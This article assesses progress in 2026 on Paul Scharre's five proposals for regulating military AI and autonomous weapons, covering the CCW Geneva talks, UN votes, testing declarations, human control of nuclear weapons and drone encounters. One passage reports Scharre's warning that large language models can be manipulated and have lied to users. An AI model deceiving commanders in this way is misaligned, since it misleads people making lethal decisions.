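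Hegseth did put pressure on the existing rules. He listed testing and certification among the areas where the Pentagon must eliminate "blockers", and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Since the directive is Pentagon policy, the board could presumably waive parts of it. Hegseth also told officials to bring existing AI policy into line with his strategy, and to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days, so that suppliers could not forbid uses the law permits.

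President Trump went further on 5 June and ordered the Pentagon to update the directive itself. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. Congress may intervene, as a Senate committee's draft defence bill would regulate autonomous weapons in detail, while the House version leaves more to the Pentagon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Senate text's path to final passage as uncertain.

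The contract language led to the dispute with Anthropic, whose terms banned using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic refused on 26 February to accept all lawful uses, and on 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In August a federal judge in California struck down the wider measures against the company but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, as Popular AI reported in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion of Claude under a different law, by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that case, and on 20 November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the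 court was likely to agree. Scharre discussed the dispute for CNAS in March but did not state whether governments or companies should set the limits. He wrote that militaries need rules because they will want their weapons to work as intended, which suggests that he expects militaries to make many of the rules themselves.

That reason for having rules covers only some of the dangers. An army has a strong incentive to fix a drone that flies into the wrong building, but less incentive to worry about a weapon that works as designed and kills civilians because somebody chose the target carelessly. Scharre's 2024 arguments about civilians and surrendering soldiers apply even when an army is satisfied with its weapon.

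Horowitz considers the fight with Anthropic needless, because as far as he knows the Pentagon was not trying to build autonomous weapons that run on large language models. A model that runs only in a data centre can't control a weapon that has no data link. He worries more about senior commanders who trust software such as Maven too much. Scharre, too, wrote in Foreign Policy in April that the dangers of military AI go beyond autonomous weapons. He warned that large language models fail in unfamiliar ways, can be manipulated, and have even lied to their users. A commander who relies on one could have plenty of information about a target but no good way to tell which parts are false. The human-control rule would help only if "sufficient information" meant information that somebody had checked.

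## How far have states gone towards his five proposals?

Two UN bodies, the CCW and the General Assembly, could adopt Scharre's rule on human control or his ban on antipersonnel autonomous weapons. The CCW's 128 member states decide by consensus and last banned a weapon in 1995, when they outlawed lasers designed to blind people. The General Assembly, which includes all 193 UN members, decides by vote. Its resolutions on weapons are not binding, but a majority can open treaty negotiations without the agreement of the big military powers. In December 2016, a majority voted to negotiate a treaty banning nuclear weapons. States finished the text the following July, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty.

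Supporters of new rules on autonomous weapons therefore have two unattractive options. They can negotiate in the CCW, where Russia and the United States take part but can veto any proposal, or in the General Assembly, where those two countries would lose the vote but could then ignore the treaty. So far most governments have preferred to keep trying the CCW.

### Geneva, November 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states in 2023 to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots. Support for starting negotiations grew quickly as that date approached. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom counted just over 40 states in favour when CCW experts met in March 2026 and more than 70 by the end of that week. On 22 October, a group of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the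 end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which cites the Guardian. The CCW's review conference opened on 16 November. Halfway through it, Stop Killer Robots published its own count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that delegates avoided the Russian veto for a while by meeting informally. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians deliberately used up the available time, while the Americans looked for wording that everybody could accept.

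Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft's only instruction to states was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 a.m. both had been removed. The Russian head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), matches his account of the result.

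States will now "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and a group of government experts will report in 2028. They have not decided whether the instrument will be binding. The previous mandate asked the experts to "consider and formulate" only "a set of elements of an instrument" (reproduced in a meeting report, UN, 2025). The experts may now write the instrument itself, which is a small step forward for three years' work. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step (release reprinted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC, 2026).

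The deleted phrase matters more to Scharre's proposals than the verb does, because a ban on antipersonnel autonomous weapons is a prohibition, and limits on where and for how long a weapon may search are restrictions. The mandate doesn't exclude either, but Russia has shown that it will resist both. His human-control rule starts from a better position, because drafts the CCW experts discussed in 2024 and 2025 already included human judgement and control suited to the context, and limits on targets, duration and area. Those drafts had no general ban on targeting people.

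Accounts of the European positions conflict. Stanciuc, citing Politico, writes that France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, that Germany wanted an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol, and that Britain resisted binding rules. According to the Guardian, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), all three preferred a non-binding agreement. Yet France and Germany had joined the October call for a strict negotiating mandate. They may have softened their position once they saw that Russia would not compromise, or wanted negotiations without promising to accept the outcome.

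China, Ukraine and Iran expressed support for a new protocol or were at least willing to consider one. Beijing risks little by taking this position while Moscow is blocking a protocol. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, observes that China has backed some kind of ban on and off for years while its armed forces try to automate nearly every part of warfare. Still, the powers opposed to binding rules do not form a single bloc, and a treaty signed by China would be much harder to dismiss than one signed only by countries with small armies.

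The conference is awkward for both Scharre's case and the campaigners'. He expected Russia and the United States to reject a total ban, and they would have. But Russia also refused a far milder text, which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding, so asking for less did not win its support.

### The votes in New York

The General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. Russia voted against it, complaining that the text undermined the CCW's work, according to the UN's *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). In 2024, 161 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee voted for a second resolution and 3 voted against. Stop Killer Robots says this resolution set up the first talks open to every UN member. A third resolution, which urged the CCW to finish the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations, passed the full Assembly in December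 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The committee voted again in October 2026, with 163 states in support, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

Support at that level is impressive, but it has hardly changed in two years and is only for holding talks. Only 98 states told the Geneva conference that they wanted binding law. Some of the other 65 or so are not CCW members and had no say there, while others will vote for a resolution because it doesn't commit them to anything.

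Ninety-eight states would be enough to start a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did with cluster munitions after a similar deadlock. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to work outside the CCW, and campaigners quoted in The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) already wanted this before the conference ended. The new mandate makes a separate treaty harder to start in the short run, because any government reluctant to offend Washington can now say it would rather wait for the experts' report in 2028.

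### Sharing how to test

The third proposal, better testing, ought to be the easiest of the five, because it needs no treaty and weapons that work are in every army's own interest. States have pursued it mainly through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding statement that the United States launched in February 2023 and revised that November.

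States that endorse the declaration say they will review the legality of their military AI, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and train operators not to trust the software too readily. They also promise to define what each system is for, test it rigorously for those uses throughout its life, and keep the ability to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. They should also check that safety features still work in software that keeps learning after deployment.

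The declaration doesn't specify how reliable a system must be or what counts as a rigorous test. It also doesn't require anyone to share test methods or results, which was the point of Scharre's proposal. Endorsing states promise only to release appropriate information about how they carry out the measures, and each state decides what is appropriate. The February text also included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but Washington removed it from the November version.

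Armies have good reason to be cautious about sharing test results, because an enemy who learned that a drone mistakes tractors for tanks in fog would know when to attack and what to hide behind. But they could still share their test methods. For instance, they could agree that a test should include jamming, bad weather and an opponent who tries to fool the software, without revealing how their own drones performed.

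By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, though China and Russia had not. The Trump administration may no longer promote it. A parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has produced pledges that overlap with the declaration. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the 2024 pledge in Seoul. At the next summit, held in Spain in early 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed, and Hiebert lists the United States, China, Russia and Israel among those that refused. The US refusal doesn't necessarily mean it has abandoned the declaration, but Hegseth's AI strategy makes the Pentagon unlikely to press other countries for more thorough testing.

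### Nuclear weapons

No country is known to have come closer to automating a nuclear launch than the Soviet Union. In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that an American strike could kill them before they ordered retaliation, so their engineers built a system called Perimeter, which went into service in 1985. The journalist David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009).

In a crisis, Soviet leaders could activate Perimeter in advance. Sensors then looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as flashes, tremors and radiation. If they found any, the system checked whether its links to the high command still worked. If the links had failed, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker, who needed no further permission. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered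 a version without the officers and rejected it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still in operation.

Because a person made the last decision, a Soviet diplomat could plausibly have signed a pledge of human control. But the officers would have known almost nothing except that the conditions for launch had been met. A pledge that only requires a human decision has the same weakness as a 20-second approval of an air strike, because the person deciding may know too little to judge whether to attack.

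Britain promised in June 2022 to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control whatever AI it used in its strategic systems. In a joint paper for that year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain, France and the United States committed to maintaining human control and involvement for all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States included a similar commitment in its nuclear policy review that October. Russia has made no comparable public pledge.

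On 16 November 2024, nine months after Scharre's essay appeared, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The White House included this in its written account of the meeting, and the Chinese government's summary contained a similar statement. It was the first such statement by China's leader alongside an American president.

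Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, in the same week as the Geneva conference. Trump said afterwards that both sides wanted some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, reported in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Bessent's version would go well beyond the Lima sentence by covering conventional strikes as well as nuclear ones, but officials who disagreed about what was said would have no text to consult.

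The Lima sentence is narrower than the three-power pledge in that it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported the warning as a false alarm. He was right, as the satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. If software had filtered the data and given him a high-confidence warning, he would have had less reason to doubt it. A president with a few minutes to decide depends even more on what the warning system reports. The American, British and French pledge covers this problem with the word "informing", but it doesn't specify how much of a warning system software may run.

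No outsider can verify any of these promises. Inspectors can count missiles and silos, but to show that a person controls a launch, a government would have to open its most secret command systems. Even then, it could change the software the next day. Rivals could learn something from military exercises, training manuals and the number of officers on duty, but not enough to rule out a hidden automatic mode.

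The pledges may hold anyway, because leaders rarely want a machine to start a nuclear war without them. But a government that fears it will be killed in a first strike may want retaliation to go ahead without it, as the Soviet Perimeter system was designed to allow. Summit statements do not remove that fear.

### When drones meet

Scharre models his last proposal on a Cold War success, the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. Their ships and aircraft had harassed one another constantly in the 1960s. Two Soviet warships scraped the American destroyer USS Walker in the Sea of Japan on consecutive days in May 1967, and a Soviet bomber crashed near an American aircraft carrier a year later. The agreement required captains to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions, stay well clear of the other side's ships and signal their manoeuvres.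 It also banned them from simulating attacks by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at each other. The two navies met every year to review what had gone wrong.

The agreement did not reduce the size of either fleet. It worked because both navies wanted to avoid an accidental war and could recognise a breach. The annual meetings also let admirals from the two sides raise complaints with each other before a quarrel reached the politicians.

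Drones have already caused incidents of this kind. In June 2019 Iran shot down a US Global Hawk, a large unarmed surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the aircraft had entered its airspace, which Washington denied. Trump approved air strikes in return, then called them off after hearing that about 150 people might die, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. In March 2023 two Russian fighters intercepted a US Reaper drone over the Black Sea and dumped fuel on it. According to the Pentagon, one of the fighters hit the drone's propeller, forcing its American operators to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact.

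Both drones had remote pilots, and neither fired. Scharre worries about a drone programmed to fire back. If the Global Hawk had carried missiles and attacked the battery that fired at it, Iranian soldiers would probably have died before anyone in Washington knew of the clash. Trump would have been deciding how to respond after the drone had already killed people, not whether to kill people over the loss of a drone. Iran's leaders would have had to decide whether an American commander had ordered the attack, and they might have taken any explanation that the software had acted alone as an excuse.

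The Reaper case is harder to program for. Dumping fuel on an aircraft is hostile but not obviously an attack, and the collision may have been bad flying. A human operator could put up with the fuel and wait. The designer of an autonomous drone would have to decide in advance which of these acts justified shooting down a fighter with a person inside. A low threshold could let a clumsy pilot start a battle, while a high one could let enemy pilots harass the drone up to the limit if they found out what it was.

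States could settle some of this by agreeing that armed drones must identify themselves, keep a set distance from crewed ships and aircraft, and return fire only if a person approves. The last rule would do most to prevent an accidental war, but it would also leave a drone defenceless whenever its radio link failed, and armies are giving drones autonomy because links fail. States would find the rule easier to accept for peacetime patrols than in a war. Breaches would also be harder to judge than in 1972, when a captain could see a gun turning towards him, because nobody can see a drone's instructions for returning fire until it follows them.

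The United States and China signed a memorandum in 2014 on safe conduct when their warships and military aircraft meet, but the two governments wrote it with crews in mind. The closest they have come to a new effort was after a Trump–Xi summit in September 2026, when Washington announced a dialogue with Beijing on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither government has made clear whether the channel covers a clash between military drones. Even if it does, it lets officials explain themselves only after a drone has fired, whereas the 1972 agreement set rules for captains to follow beforehand. Russia, whose fighters brought down the Reaper, is not part of the channel.

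| Proposal | Forum | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard of human control | CCW and General Assembly | No agreed standard. CCW experts will report on a draft instrument in 2028, and its legal force is undecided. |
| Ban on antipersonnel autonomous weapons | CCW and General Assembly | No ban. The CCW mandate omits the words "prohibitions and restrictions". |
| Shared testing practices | Political declaration and REAIM summits | 58 states had endorsed general testing commitments by late 2024, with no duty to share methods. The United States and China refused the 2026 REAIM pledge. |
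| Human control of nuclear weapons | National pledges and summit statements | Pledges from the United States, Britain and France, and a US–Chinese statement from 2024. No comparable Russian pledge, no treaty and no verification. |
| Rules for encounters between drones | No dedicated forum | No agreement. The US–China channel for AI incidents might cover some cases. |
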